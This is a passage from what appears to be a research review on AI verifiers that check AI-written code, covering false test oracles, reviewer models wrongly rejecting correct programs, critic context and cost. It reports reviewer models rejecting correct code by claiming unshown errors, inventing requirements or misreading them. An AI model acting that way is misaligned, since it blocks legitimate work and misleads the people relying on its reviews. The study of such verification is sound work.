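| Claude, specification and code | 11 | 6 |
| Claude, two phases | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, two phases | 4 | 0 |

The implementer's own tests blocked none of the programs. Genuine false oracles made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, but one is enough to block a program. If 0.7% of tests are false oracles and they occur independently, a set of 100 tests has about an even chance of containing at least one.

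Discarding every test that failed on the reference program still left two programs blocked. Both had failed tests that required the service to accept passwords with characters that can't be encoded. The specification doesn't specify whether it should, and the reference program happened to accept such passwords. Checking tests against a single correct program therefore doesn't expose every false oracle. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) addresses this by also running checks on other valid programs that differ from the reference wherever the specification allows.

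A verifier can also write less demanding tests. *Veritas* (2026) recommends making each check as loose as it can be while still distinguishing correct code from incorrect code, for example by checking the type of an error instead of its exact message. For a resent payment, the test should check the number of transactions, not the wording of the confirmation.

Sion and April's main answer is to let the implementer dispute a counterexample and show the dispute to a person. This worked for the harness defect, and no program became incorrect because of an invalid counterexample. It is riskier if the implementer has misread the specification, since it may then dispute a valid counterexample. The person who settles the dispute then needs to read the rule itself. The rule also has to be right, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct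 specification still needs a human.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Verifiers that only read the code have a similar problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide whether each program met its requirement, without running it or seeing any summary. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a repair.

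These are the results for three of the models on the HumanEval tasks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected, yes or no only | Correct programs rejected, fullest prompt | Faulty programs accepted, yes or no only | Faulty programs accepted, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

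Prompts that asked for more led the models to reject more programs, both correct and faulty. If Claude checked 100 programs with the fullest prompt and 90 were correct, at these rates it would reject about 32 of the correct programs and nearly all of the ten faulty ones. Fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be right.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without a testable example. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement it had added, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because a short requirement can allow more than one reading and the "correct" program follows only one.

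Running the code removed many of the wrong rejections. When a model proposed a repair, Jin and Chen ran the original and the repaired program on the benchmark's tests and on new ones. If the original passed, and the repair either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, the share of correct HumanEval programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. The share of faulty programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 points for any model on any of the three benchmarks.

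An ordinary verifier has no trusted set of tests to run, so we can't expect the same improvement from it. Most of the models are also old. But the result supports the rule, already in Sion and April's procedure, that an objection should include an input, the wrong output and the requirement it violates. A claim that "the logic is wrong" would not be enough to send the program back.

### Context that the verifier loses

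A verifier that does not see the implementer's session can miss information it needs. Even if it gets the owner's later messages, it lacks facts that the implementer discovered on its own, such as a limit on key length in the payment provider's system, and it may report a workaround for that limit as an error.

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured whether seeing the rest of the agent's session helps the verifier. They compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models on tasks from two benchmarks. Four used a separate critic that started in a fresh context, received the task and the agent's changes, and could run the program but not edit it. Two of those four also gave the critic the record of the agent's session. The critic based its checks either on the task alone or on the task and the agent's assumptions and claims.

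The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved after the agent had acted on the critic's findings, in percentage points.

| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Task and agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task and changes | Task only | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task, changes and session | Task and agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
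| Task, changes and session | Task only | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Showing the critic the session record raised scores by about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised scores by 1.0 point for one kind of critic and lowered them by 2.7 points for the other. On 18 visual tasks that people judged, the designs without the record did better. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default.

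In three of the four comparisons, following the task alone brought a gain 1.0 to 1.5 points larger than also following the agent's claims. In the fourth, the gain was 2.2 points smaller. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show which design is better. In the Terminal-Bench comparison without the session record, the two designs also had different starting points, and the one that used the agent's claims finished slightly ahead (62.7% against 62.0%).

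This experiment comes closer than Sion and April's to testing how an implementer's claims influence a verifier that has the task. But it measured solved tasks rather than detected errors, and a critic told to follow the task could still read the agent's claims if it had the session record.

### What the extra checking costs

Sion and April's verifiers used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per run, on top of what the implementer had used. The two-phase Claude verifier used the most, about twice as many as the one that saw only the specification, and its detection rate was 4.8 points higher.

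A cheaper model can do some of this work. With a low-cost critic, Zhang and colleagues' four designs raised the total cost, including repairs, by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Rejecting the coding agent's first attempt to finish, so that it had to reconsider its own work, raised the cost by 48% to 76% over the baseline and usually helped less.

Restricting what the verifier reads can also save money. Giving the critic the session record raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues found that spending extra tokens on additional critics was more reliable. On Terminal-Bench, four independent critics raised the share of solved tasks from 62.7% to 65.8%, at 1.33 times the total cost of using one.
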